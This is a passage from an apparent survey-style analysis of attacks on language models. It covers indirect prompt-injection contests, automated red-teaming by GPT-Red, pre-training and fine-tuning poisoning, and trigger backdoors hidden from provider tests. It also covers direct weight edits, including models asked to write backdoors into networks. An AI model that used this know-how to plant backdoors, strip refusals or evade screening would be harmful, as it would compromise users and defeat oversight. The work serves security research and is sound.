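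The participants made about 272,000 attempts, and 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Everyone attacked under the same rules, so differences in access can't explain the 17-fold difference between models. Attacks still succeeded at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios for Opus 4.5 and in all 37 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of the models had their step-by-step reasoning switched off, which may have made them easier to attack.

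These attackers knew more than most real ones would. They could read the whole conversation up to the attack, knew exactly which action they had to cause, and could watch the agent respond before trying again. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks. Someone who plants text on a web page usually has to guess what the user will ask and which tools the agent has.

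An attacker can make up for some of this missing access by rehearsing. The fraudster who targeted the bank's chatbot could open an account at the same bank, send it penny payments and read the chatbot's summaries. That would give the fraudster text answers from the same system, and the finished attack would work on customers whose conversations the fraudster never sees.

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) shows that practising on a simulation can work against a real system. OpenAI trained a model, GPT-Red, to attack other models. It gave GPT-Red a description of an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office and a simulated copy to practise on. GPT-Red then attacked the real machine and achieved all three of its goals. It cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, had the machine order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order.

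Results on OpenAI's own models go against the access view more directly. A user who types instructions to override the developer's (a direct injection) has more control over the conversation than an attacker who can only plant a document (an indirect one). Yet TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks and 3.77% of the indirect ones. The indirect attacks succeeded about 75 times as often, though this ratio is only a rough guide because the two tests used different scenarios. The model's trust in the channel seems to have mattered more than the attacker's privileges.

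Newer models resist both kinds of attack better. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra withstood 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 99.99% of direct ones. OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red's attacks and also uses GPT-Red in these tests, so an unfamiliar attacker could succeed more often than these figures suggest.

Willison (2026) makes a similar point about an email assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6, which didn't reveal a secret in about 6,000 attempts to extract it. If those attempts were a random sample of all possible attacks, the true success rate would probably be below 0.05%. But attackers don't choose at random, and a new kind of attack can still succeed. Willison advises against relying on such a system where a prompt injection could do irreversible damage.

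### People against automated search

Results from human attackers also help show how much access matters, because people work from the text and don't use gradients. In a 2025 study, Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants and compared their results with those of an automated search on a selected set of defended systems. Together, the participants beat every system, even where they had only limited information and feedback, while the search succeeded 69% of the time. The comparison somewhat favours the participants, because it counts the best result from a large group.

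By July 2026, automated attacks had overtaken human ones in at least one setting. OpenAI rebuilt the competition that Dziemian and colleagues had run and set GPT-Red against GPT-5.1. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for people. Like a human attacker, it sends a prompt, reads the response and tries again, so its higher success rate did not depend on gradients from the target.

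GPT-Red did have an advantage that outsiders lack, because OpenAI trained it against a varied group of defending models, using as much computing power as some of the company's largest post-training runs. An outsider with a text-only account couldn't send as many queries as that training required without attracting attention. Someone with an open-weight model could train a similar attacker against it, but results from Dziemian and colleagues suggest that many of the resulting attacks would fail on the most resistant closed models.

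### Changing only the access

None of these studies changes access while keeping everything else the same. *SoK* comes closest, but its text-only and local attacks differ in number, design and computing budget. A cleaner experiment would use one open-weight model that is hard to jailbreak. With open weights, researchers can imitate every lower level of access by hiding parts of the model. One team would get the weights, another the token probabilities, and a third only the text. A fourth would get no answers from the target and would have to develop its attacks on a substitute model. All the teams would have the same requests and computing power but could choose their own methods.

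It would be useful to measure how each team's success grows with its number of queries, counting only requests that the model refuses when asked plainly. If the text-only team eventually matches the team that has the weights, then access mainly affects how many queries an attack needs. A lasting gap would mean that some attacks depend on seeing inside the model, and providers would have a stronger reason to hide token probabilities as well as weights. The fourth team should try both a close relative of the target and an unrelated model, since the high transfer rate that Li and colleagues found may depend on the models being closely related.

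The answers would need to be judged carefully. *SoK* gave one automated judge the same answers twice, once with the original harmful request and once with the disguised version, and the measured success rate changed by 71 to 87 percentage points. An error that large would hide any plausible effect of access.

For indirect injection, the experiment should vary what the attackers know about the victim's conversation. Some would see all of it, as in the competition, and others would know only that the target is, say, a bank's chatbot. The security company Gray Swan, which organised that competition, has repeated it several times in 2026. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also describes a three-week Gray Swan bug bounty, a contest that pays people for finding flaws in agents as companies actually deploy them. If the organisers record what each participant knew and how many tries each attack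 took, the bounty could show how much of the competition's success rate remains when attackers have to guess.

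## What does an attacker gain by changing the weights?

An attacker who changes a model's weights doesn't need to be present when the model misbehaves. Yang and colleagues call model-change attacks the most powerful of their three classes, but say they can't reach closed models. Whether either claim holds depends on how the attacker changes the weights. Planting items in the training data requires no access to the model. Further training requires the weights or an account with a fine-tuning service. Editing the weights directly requires write access to the file that stores them.

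### Planting data

Planting a backdoor adds a second goal to training. Let D be the honest training data, P a set of inputs the attacker has chosen, Δ the trigger and y* the output the attacker wants. Training then looks for

θ′ = argmin_θ [ Σ_D L(f_θ(x), y) + λ Σ_P L(f_θ(x ⊕ Δ), y*) ],

where x ⊕ Δ is the input with the trigger added. The first sum keeps ordinary answers right, and the second ties the trigger to y*. Someone who runs the training can choose λ, and so decide how much the backdoor counts. A poisoner has no control over λ and can only enlarge the second sum by planting more items. Whether poisoning is practical therefore depends largely on how many items it takes.

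Researchers used to assume that a poisoner needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would protect large models because developers train them on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. The standard amount of data was about 20 tokens per weight, so the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

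The backdoor made a model write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared in its input. Souly and colleagues measured the effect by the rise in perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token, and counted a rise of 50 as a success. A perplexity of 200 means that each token is about as unpredictable as a pick from 200 equally likely ones. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100.

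For the 13-billion-weight model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. At 0.1% of the data, a figure from earlier work, the attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of that length.

One likely reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the dilution. The clean text also never contains the trigger, so adding more of it probably does little to teach the model a different response to it.

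The same pattern held in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger and to refuse the rest. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples and changed little when they raised the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000. They found the same when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's service. If this carries over to the bank, it can't protect its chatbot from the contractor's invented chats by adding more clean ones.

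### Harder behaviour needs more poison

Teaching a model to produce gibberish is easy, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their pre-training backdoors would survive the fine-tuning that turns a model into an assistant. But they found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poison. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a user's computer. The backdoor made the agent run a command the attacker chose. One trigger was a rare string that an attacker would have to get into the agent's input. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, so a user at that company might trigger the backdoor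 by accident.

| Weights in the model | Success with the company's name | Success with the rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These figures count a prompt as a success if the agent produced the command at least once in 32 tries, so the rate for a single try is lower. All three models had the same amount of training data and poison, so the larger models were more vulnerable because of their size, not their training sets. The backdoor barely showed in the pre-trained models, so testing them before fine-tuning would probably have missed it. It appeared after the first round of clean fine-tuning, which taught the models the conversation format that agents use, and later rounds hardly weakened it.

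The attack took far more text than the gibberish one. At 0.1%, the poison was 100 million tokens, compared with about 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Hu and colleagues also tried much smaller amounts with the rare string on the largest model. With 2,500 short documents, or about 500,000 tokens, the agent ran the command on only 1.4% of prompts, although a similar amount of text had reliably produced gibberish. The results for these smaller amounts come from single training runs and are noisy, since 20 times as much poison gave a success rate of only 0.8%.

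For one simple behaviour, the number of documents needed to plant a backdoor doesn't seem to grow with the model, at least up to 13 billion weights. The figure of 250 may not hold for other backdoors.

### Getting the poison into the data

Both teams put their poison straight into the training set. A real attacker has to post it somewhere and hope that it gets through. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance for comments on public web pages. They split it into three steps: the page must have comments, the comment must survive conversion to plain text, and the page must pass the developer's filters. The estimate was

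0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

or 0.13%. To get 250 poisoned documents into the data at that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages.

That is within reach of automated posting, but the estimate may make the attack look easier than it is. Graf and colleagues replaced real comments in saved copies of pages instead of posting on live sites, so no moderator or spam filter could remove the poison. Their test comments averaged 37.5 words, while the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments might not be enough. Posting comments looks much less practical for the agent backdoor. At 0.1% of the data, it used about 500,000 documents, and placing that many through comments would mean trying to post on nearly 400 million pages.

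Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training on it, which removes some kinds of poison better than others. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish-style attacks but left about two thirds of planted false claims intact. Planting poison in advertisements failed because the crawlers don't save advertisement text.

Image datasets can be cheaper targets. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats from generative AI, cites an estimate that poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M (about 40,000 of its 400 million image-caption pairs) would cost about $60.

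Graf and colleagues also trained small models on text favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. The bias appeared at every size, but fine-tuning on clean data removed more of it from larger models. About 40% of the effect remained in a model with 65 million weights, and less than 15% in one with 709 million.

This seems to contradict Hu and colleagues' finding that larger models were more vulnerable after fine-tuning. The results may differ because the studies implanted different kinds of behaviour. A preference between companies has no trigger, so ordinary fine-tuning can shift it along with the model's other opinions. Clean data that never contains a trigger doesn't train the model to respond differently to one. Neither study tested both kinds of poison, so this explanation is only a guess.

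### Further training

An attacker who can fine-tune a model supplies the examples and can be sure that the model will learn from them, without having to hide anything in a large dataset.

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service on 10 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers, for less than $0.20. A judge model gave the worst possible rating to 88.8% of the fine-tuned model's answers to 330 other harmful requests, up from 1.8% before fine-tuning. OpenAI's screening didn't block even a set of 100 such examples.

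The model already has knowledge about crime. Ten examples can add little to it, but they can change how the model responds to requests. With Llama 2, an open-weight model, training on the 10 examples took just five updates of the weights, and the same measure rose from 0.3% to 50%. Qi and colleagues concluded that safety training had made only fairly superficial changes.

Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened the refusals. After training on Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers, GPT-3.5 gave the worst-rated answers to 31.8% of the harmful requests, up from 5.5%. The bank could therefore weaken its own chatbot's refusals by fine-tuning it on customer service chats, even without an attacker. Adding examples of refusals to the training data helped but didn't restore the original behaviour. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 refusal examples with 100 harmful ones, the rate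 fell from 91.8% to 23%.

*Shadow Alignment* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), by a different group from the survey's, reports much the same result for eight open-weight models from five organisations. The attack took 100 training examples and about an hour on one graphics processor. The models gave prohibited answers to between 0% and 25.5% of 200 test questions before the attack, and to at least 98% afterwards. The test questions came from categories that the training examples had left out, and the effect carried over to Chinese and French even though the training was in English. The models also kept their abilities. The larger Llama 2 model, for example, averaged 55.1% on six general tests, down from 55.8%.

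Those results concern old models and, in GPT-3.5's case, an early version of a provider's screening. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) tested newer services in July 2025. OpenAI screened customers' training data, as did Amazon, which offered fine-tuning of Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, but Google's Vertex AI did not. The researchers got harmful training examples past both screens, and the strongest attacks brought models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google close to the maximum score for detailed, useful answers to harmful requests. A fine-tuning job on a closed model cost $50 on average and took between 1.5 and 4 hours.

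An attacker needs to get only one harmful dataset past a provider's screening. A provider can make this harder by also testing the finished model, but an attacker can hide the change by making it appear mainly when a request contains a trigger. Qi and colleagues produced a version of GPT-3.5 that gave answers with the worst harmfulness rating to 4.2% of harmful requests asked plainly and to 63.3% of the same requests with a trigger added. A provider that tested it without the trigger would have found it almost as safe as the original.

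Murphy and colleagues attacked models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are now well behind the leading ones, and providers may have improved their screening since. OpenAI is withdrawing its fine-tuning service, but models that customers have already tuned will keep running for now. A customer who has removed a model's refusals could therefore keep using that model unless OpenAI detects it.

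### Editing the stored numbers

An attacker with write access to the weights can skip training. Suppose the bank has a small model that sorts payments into "genuine" and "fraud". Just before it decides, the model has reduced each payment to three numbers, h₁, h₂ and h₃, and it scores the two labels as

genuine = h₁ + w·h₃ and fraud = h₂.

The third number is 1 if the payment's reference contains an unusual word and 0 otherwise. Its weight in the original model is w = 0, so it has no effect on the model's output. An attacker changes w to 5.

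| Payment | h₁, h₂, h₃ | Original scores (genuine, fraud) | Scores after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 1, 3, 0 | 1, 3 | 1, 3 |
| Suspicious, with the unusual word | 1, 3, 1 | 1, 3 | 6, 3 |

Changing one weight has created a backdoor. The model still catches suspicious payments unless they contain the word.

The same idea works with a whole layer. If the layer multiplies its input h by a matrix W, the attacker looks for a direction k that is strongly present in h when the trigger appears and almost absent otherwise. The edited matrix is

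W′ = W + v kᵀ / (k · k), so W′h = W h + v (k · h) / (k · k).

The second term adds a vector v, which pushes the model towards the attacker's output in proportion to how much of k the input contains. Without the trigger, k · h is close to zero and the layer behaves as before. In a large model, few directions k keep k · h close to zero on all ordinary inputs, so an edit can also damage unrelated answers. Finding a good direction has usually taken expertise, sample data and many runs of the model.

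*Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (Wang, Lu and Li, 2026) tested whether language models could do this work instead. Five language models received the weights of other networks and a written description of the backdoor to add. They got no examples of the task and couldn't run the target network or compute its gradients. The targets were a small network that reads handwritten digits, a larger one that classifies photographs, and Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model that sorted news articles into four subjects.

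GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all three targets, and each edited network gave the attacker's answer on every triggered test input:

| Target | Weights that Astra changed | Accuracy on ordinary inputs before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit reader | 6 | 94.99% | 94.99% |
| Photo classifier | 83,407 (0.75%) | 91.96% | 90.53% |
| News sorter | 119,300 (0.02%) | 94.79% | 94.50% |

The other four editors all succeeded on the digit reader, and three of them also succeeded on the photo classifier, though some of their edits did a lot of damage. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's edit, for example, cut the photo classifier's accuracy to 69.47%. None of the four succeeded on the language model, where their edits worked on at most 3.45% of triggered inputs.

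These targets are tiny by current standards, and choosing one of four labels is much simpler than writing an answer or running a command. Wang and colleagues also lacked complete records of attempts, so they can't say how often a request succeeds or how often the editing models refuse. Fine-tuning on poisoned data worked just as well on the news sorter, but with direct editing an attacker doesn't need training data or knowledge of how the network works. Direct editing still requires write access, which no ordinary chat service gives its customers.

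Wang and colleagues also cite a November 2026 Microsoft Research study in which researchers backdoored agents by reprogramming a small number of dormant neurons. The method relied on observing the model while it ran, and a coding assistant had helped the researchers find the idea for it. Language models may therefore make editing weights easier even when they can't do all of it themselves.

### Are closed models out of reach?

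Yang and colleagues claim that model-change attacks can't reach closed models. This is true of direct editing, unless the attacker breaks into the provider's systems or already works there, but it isn't true of attacks through fine-tuning services. Qi and colleagues in 2023 and Murphy and colleagues in 2025 both used these services to change closed models without seeing their weights, although they changed only the versions in their own accounts.

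Poisoning is the more serious exception in principle, because it could reach the version that everyone uses. Developers of closed models also train on public web text, so outsiders' writing can affect the weights even when the weights are private. Souly and colleagues and Hu and colleagues showed how poisoned training data affects a model, and Graf and colleagues estimated how much poison would get into the data. But none of them planted text on the live web and then found its effect in a commercial model. The largest model in the pre-training experiments had 13 billion weights, and large providers may filter their data more strictly than the public pipeline that Graf and colleagues tested.

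The three routes also differ in how much control the attacker has over the result. Someone who edits the weights directly can set every one of them, but only in a copy they can write to. A customer of a fine-tuning service chooses the examples and leaves the rest of the training to the provider. Someone who poisons the training data could affect millions of users but controls only a small fraction of that data. "Most powerful" is therefore a fair description of an attacker who holds the weights, but much less so of an outsider who wants to change someone else's closed model.

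### Lasting effects and other people's models

An altered input has an effect only while it is present. If the fraudster stops sending penny payments, the bank's chatbot returns to normal once the old ones are no longer in its input. Changed weights stay in place until someone retrains or replaces the model. In Hu and colleagues' largest model, the company-name backdoor worked on 92% of prompts after the first round of clean fine-tuning and 92.7% after the last. This persistence isn't guaranteed, since Souly and colleagues and Graf and colleagues both saw fading, and the attacker may not control later training.

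Changed weights can also affect people the attacker has never contacted. An indirect prompt injection can do this too, but the attacker has to get it to each victim. With the company-name trigger, the victim's own files activate the backdoor. Blocking that trigger would mean blocking ordinary file paths, so Hu and colleagues recommend checking the agent's commands before they run.

The change can spread further when developers build new models on the altered one. Yang and colleagues describe three ways this happens:

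- Researchers trained a version of CLIP on poisoned image-caption pairs. Systems that used it to interpret pictures inherited the fault.
- Others put a backdoor into an image model that had learned from unlabelled pictures, and classifiers built on top of it inherited the backdoor.
- A third group put one into a reward model, the kind of model that scores answers during fine-tuning. Any language model trained on its scores could pick up the backdoor.

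The supply chain is attractive to an attacker who can't reach a company's systems. The attacker can upload a doctored copy of a popular open-weight model, present it as an improved version, and wait for the company to build its chatbot on it. Getting the company to choose the doctored model over the original may be the hardest part.

Ordinary quality tests are unlikely to reveal the tampering. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% on a set of standard tests, against 58.3% for a clean one. Comparing the file with a trusted copy of the original would reveal even a six-number edit, but the bank would expect an "improved version" to differ from the original.

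### What it costs

| Route | Access needed | Reported cost or scale | Who gets the changed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planting data | A place in the training data | 250 documents for gibberish, with far more for reliable harmful actions | Everyone who uses the trained model |
| A fine-tuning service | A customer account | About $50 and 1.5 to 4 hours per job | The customer, and anyone the customer lets use it |
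| Fine-tuning a downloaded model | The weights | 100 examples and about an hour on one graphics processor | The attacker, and anyone who takes a copy |
| Direct editing | Write access to the weights | From 6 numbers to 0.75% of the weights, in small networks | Anyone who runs that copy |

Attackers can usually afford fine-tuning. For someone who only wants harmful answers, it costs more than typing a jailbreak prompt, but the fine-tuned model answers almost every request, usually without the loss of quality that many jailbreak prompts cause. The attacker also pays only once and can keep using the model. However, using a fine-tuning service gives the provider the attacker's account details and training examples, which someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model can keep private.

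Delay and uncertainty are bigger obstacles for a poisoner. A person writing jailbreak prompts sees each answer within seconds and can try again. A poisoner may wait months for a developer to collect the data, train the model and release it. Yang and colleagues point out that the poisoner also doesn't know whether anyone will use the planted data or how much of it an attack needs. If the backdoor doesn't work, the poisoner can't correct it in that model and has to wait for the next one.

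## Do the three classes cover every case without overlap?

The three classes overlap. Yang and colleagues' own tables list membership inference under both no-change and input-change, and backdoors and jailbreaks under both input-change and model-change.

### Names and methods

One reply is that the classes apply to methods, and a name like "jailbreak" covers several, such as prompting and fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues seem to intend this, since they put the class at the top of their scheme and the type of attack below it.

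The same reply applies to backdoors. Most backdoors come from training, but Yang and colleagues describe one that needs only a prompt instructing the model to give a fixed answer whenever a certain word appears. This attack changes the input and leaves the weights the same, so it belongs in the input class.

Three of the cited papers appear in two classes, and the reply explains two of these cases. Xu and colleagues found triggers that already worked on ordinary models, then trained new ones into a model. Perez and colleagues wrote malicious prompts and also changed the model's sampling settings. Each of these two papers contains two methods, so it makes sense to give each one two labels.

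The third case looks like a mistake. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned Vicuna, an open model, to write jailbreak prompts, then used the prompts against commercial chatbots. Yang and colleagues list this under both model-change and input-change. But the attackers changed only their own tool, and the chatbots received only prompts. The survey defines its classes by changes to the target, so this is only an input-change attack.

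Some attacks really do change both the input and the model. If each can be either original or altered, there are four combinations, not three:

f_θ(x), f_θ(x′), f_θ′(x), f_θ′(x′)

Yang, Zhu and colleagues write on their survey's companion web page, *Pre-trained-model-Security-Survey*, that attacks can change "either or both" of the input and the weights, but their scheme has no class for attacks that change both. In practice, they put these attacks in the model-change class, where they allow attackers to edit the input as well.

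This hides a difference that matters to a defender. In Hu and colleagues' rare-string backdoor, f_θ′(x′), the attacker has to alter the input, which gives the defender a chance to block the string. The victim's own files supply the trigger for their company-name backdoor, f_θ′(x).

### Definitions that don't match the entries

Yang and colleagues also build assumptions about access into each class, and many of the entries in their tables break them.

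| Class | What the definition assumes | Entries that conflict |
|---|---|---|
| No-change attacks | The target is a closed commercial model | 3 of 5 rows attack BERT or CLIP, which the survey lists as open |
| Input-change attacks | The attacker knows nothing about the model's internals | 7 of 24 rows are white-box |
| Model-change attacks | The attacker has white-box access | 5 of 17 rows are black-box |
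| No-change defences | The defender needs no details of the model | 3 of 9 rows are white-box |

The seven white-box rows under input-change include all six gradient-based rows. All five black-box rows under model-change are poisoning attacks, and all three white-box defences are backdoor scans.

The conflict over no-change attacks has a different cause. Public weights make copying a model pointless, but not membership inference, because the company can still keep the training data secret. A photographer may want to know whether a model was trained on her pictures even if its weights are public, and access to the weights makes that easier to find out.

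If the definitions are strict, 12 of the 46 attack rows break their class's rule about access. Reading the definitions as descriptions of a typical attacker avoids this, but then readers can no longer infer from the class who could have carried out an attack, which was one of the main arguments for the scheme. The simplest solution is to define the classes only by what changes and record access separately.

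### Settings, soft prompts and activations

Even then, it isn't always clear what counts as the input and what counts as the model. For example, a setting called temperature, T, controls how often a language model's software picks unlikely tokens:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose a model can start its answer with either a refusal, which scores 2, or "Sure", which scores 0. It starts with "Sure" 12% of the time at temperature 1 and 27% of the time at temperature 2. Someone who can raise the temperature and ask repeatedly will get past the refusal in fewer tries on average, without changing the input or the weights.

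Yang and colleagues call this a model-change attack. There is a mathematical case for that, because the scores come from multiplying a matrix W by a list h, and

(W h) / T = (W / T) h.

Doubling the temperature has the same effect as halving every weight in the last layer. But a customer can change a setting that the service offers without access to the weights. One of the survey's white-box entries for this kind of attack includes GPT-3, a closed model, among its targets. Vassilev and colleagues treat control over temperature as a richer form of query access. *SoK* lists attacks on decoding, the step that picks tokens, under black-box attacks, but describes them as grey-box because they need control of the settings but not the weights.

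The label affects which defence a provider chooses. A provider that treats temperature as part of the model might assume that keeping the weights private is enough, while one that treats it as part of the service would consider restricting the setting. Similar controls can have large effects. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* cites an attack that lowered the scores of tokens used in refusals and succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 69% for GCG suffixes on the same set of harmful requests.

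Yang and colleagues also count removing the system prompt as a model change. This is harder to defend, because the model reads the system prompt as text and removing it changes x. They may have chosen the label because the attackers ran open models on their own computers and could control everything. At the bank, customers can't remove the system prompt, because the bank's software adds it to every message.

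Soft prompts raise the opposite problem. A model turns each token into an embedding before processing it. A soft prompt is a set of extra embeddings, p, placed before those of the user's text, E(x):

f_θ(p, E(x))

The embeddings in a soft prompt don't have to match any real words. People train them much as they train weights, and share them as files. A soft prompt of 20 embeddings with 4,096 numbers each contains 81,920 learned numbers. Yang and colleagues classify backdoors planted in soft prompts as input-change, which fits the formula because θ stays the same.

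However, a bank that downloaded a malicious soft prompt would have much the same problem as one that downloaded a malicious model. The backdoor would affect every conversation, a text filter couldn't read the soft prompt, and a scan of the model's weights could miss it. The input-change label is useful mainly because it points to a simple remedy, which is to delete the soft prompt and keep the model.

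An attacker can also edit activations while a model runs, for instance by adding a vector v to the output of one layer. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* cites an experiment in which this cut the refusal rate of Vicuna-7B from 82% to 2%. If the layer normally computes W h + b, where b is a fixed list of weights, the edited layer computes

W h + b + v = W h + (b + v).

So an attacker could get the same result by replacing b with b + v in the stored file. *SoK* therefore groups edits to activations with edits to weights. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* covers only attacks on a running model, and acknowledges that edits to activations fit its definition imperfectly because they need access to the model's internals.

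If malicious code in the software that runs a model alters its computation, model-change is the better label, since the alteration applies to every input. The weights file would be unchanged, so a defender would need to check the software too.

### Rounding, bit flips and memory

Quantisation stores a model's weights with less precision to save memory and computing time. For example, rounding to the nearest tenth turns both 0.26 and 0.34 into 0.3. Two models can therefore behave differently before rounding and identically afterwards. Vassilev and colleagues cite research showing that an attacker can exploit this to publish a model that seems harmless at full precision but becomes harmful once a user quantises it.

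This is a model-change attack, although the victim makes the final change. The bank could test the downloaded model thoroughly, confirm that nobody had altered the file, and still run a harmful version. It would have to test the quantised model that its customers use. *SoK* notes that optimisations for running a model can also disable its safety mechanisms by accident, without an attacker.

A hardware fault can change a weight while it is in a computer's memory. An attacker may be able to flip some of the weight's bits by disturbing the memory chip. In the common 32-bit format, flipping one particular bit turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10^38. A weight that large could ruin the model's output, and a carefully chosen flip might cause a subtler change.

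*Securing Educational LLMs* (2025), a taxonomy of attacks on language models used in education, separates attacks on the model, including its parameters, from attacks on infrastructure, including hardware. A bit flip belongs in both groups because the attacker uses the hardware to alter the parameters. In Yang and colleagues' scheme, it counts only as a model change. But the attacker needs access to the machine and doesn't have to edit the stored file, so checking that file won't reveal the change. Reloading the weights would undo it, though the attacker could try again.

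Some AI agents save notes from one conversation and read them in later ones, so the effect of an attack could last beyond the conversation in which it happened. If the bank gave its chatbot such a memory, a fraudster's penny payment could get it to save a false phone number as the customer's "personal adviser", and the chatbot might recommend that number for months after the payment had stopped appearing in its input.

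This is an input-change attack because the saved note becomes part of x in each new conversation, though to the customer it would look like a backdoor in the weights. The bank can test for it by running the same conversation with the memory switched off, and fix it by deleting the note. Retraining the model would be expensive and wouldn't help if the note was still there. The example weakens the idea that altered inputs have only brief effects.

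### A grid with two axes

These cases suggest fixing the classification by using two axes. The first records what the attacker changes, with a separate row for the process of running the model. The second records the minimum access to the target that the attacker needs.

| What changes | No account | An account with text answers | An account with extra features | The weights or the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
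| Nothing | Traffic analysis | Copying from ordinary answers | Membership inference from token probabilities | Membership inference on an open model |
| The input | Indirect prompt injection, including notes planted in memory | Jailbreak prompts | Search guided by token probabilities | Images altered using gradients, and trained soft prompts |
| The running process | – | – | Changes to temperature or token scores | Edits to activations |
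| The weights | Data poisoning | – | Fine-tuning through a service | Direct edits, doctored models and bit flips |

An attack with several steps gets a cell for each step. If a poisoner plants a backdoor and later sends its trigger, the attack would get one cell for the weights and one for the input. In the company-name backdoor, the attacker only plants the backdoor, so the attack gets only the weights cell.

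The grid removes the conflicts over access, because its rows don't depend on what the attacker can see. It also makes the gaps easier to discuss. For example, the cell for changing the weights through an ordinary text account is currently empty, because such an account gives an attacker no direct way to change them. That would change if a provider trained on its customers' conversations, since customers could then plant data through their chats.

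The grid doesn't settle every borderline case. It puts soft prompts under input, though they could arguably go under the running process. It also records only the attacker's access to the target model, so a jailbreak developed on an open model, then sent to a closed one, goes in the text-answers column. This is useful to the provider, which needs to know what the attacker required from its service, but it leaves out the work done on the open model.

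*SoK* handles overlap by allowing several labels, because a single label would hide combinations. A separate review, *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, classifies each method by its dominant mechanism. That makes counting easier, but people may disagree about which mechanism is dominant. The grid's rule of one cell for each step avoids that decision, but it requires agreement on where one step ends and the next begins.

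### Does NIST already have this?

Vassilev and colleagues' four capabilities for attacks on generative models largely match the grid's rows. Resource control changes the input, while training data control and model control change the weights. Query access covers the remaining attacks by users. The taxonomy lists the attacker's knowledge separately, which Vassilev and colleagues say matters because an attacker who can't modify a model may still need to see its parameters to mount a stronger attack.

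*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) similarly separates the attacker's entry point, knowledge and role. Using more than one axis is therefore well established, and the grid mostly rearranges that idea.

The four capabilities do not match the grid exactly. "Query access" describes a channel, so it includes ordinary questions, jailbreak prompts and changes to temperature, which fall in three different rows. "Model control" spans two columns because it includes both fine-tuning services and downloaded weights. An eavesdropper who studies encrypted traffic has none of the four capabilities.

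The generative list also has no obvious place for edits to activations. The list for predictive models includes a capability called source code control, which covers changes to the algorithm's code and to outside software libraries. Adding it to the generative list would fill most of the gap. Someone who already uses the NIST taxonomy would probably gain more from that addition than from switching to a new scheme. The grid would be more useful to someone starting with Yang and colleagues' classes, because it keeps their main idea and drops the assumptions that don't fit.

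### How to tell which scheme is better

One test is whether people who work independently give the same attack the same label. Some of them will agree by luck, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which two coders agree, and p_e is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Yang and colleagues' attack tables have 5 no-change rows, 24 input-change rows and 17 model-change rows. Two coders who guessed at random in those proportions would agree 42% of the time. If the coders agreed on 80% of cases instead, kappa would be about 0.66.

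Yang and colleagues report no such test, but *Talk is (Not) Cheap* reports one for its own grid, which crosses four attacker goals with six techniques. Human coders agreed on the cell for 86.1% of 115 attacks. Two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, labelled 200 attacks and agreed on the goal for 94.5% and on the cell for 80.5%. Most disagreements were about technique.

That seems to favour sorting by goal, but agreeing on the goal by luck is easy because about three quarters of the attack types in that taxonomy share one goal, getting round a model's safety training. If the 200 attacks were spread in the same way as the taxonomy, kappa would be roughly 0.87 for goals and 0.77 for cells, which is a smaller advantage for goals. The result is also little help in judging Yang and colleagues' classes, since nearly all of these techniques would count as input changes.

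High agreement isn't enough to make a scheme useful. Classifying attacks by the first letter of their names would give perfect agreement, but the classes would be useless. *Security Assessment and Mitigation Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.89 for six categories of prompt attack, such as role impersonation and obfuscation. This suggests that the categories are easy to recognise, but doesn't show that they are useful.

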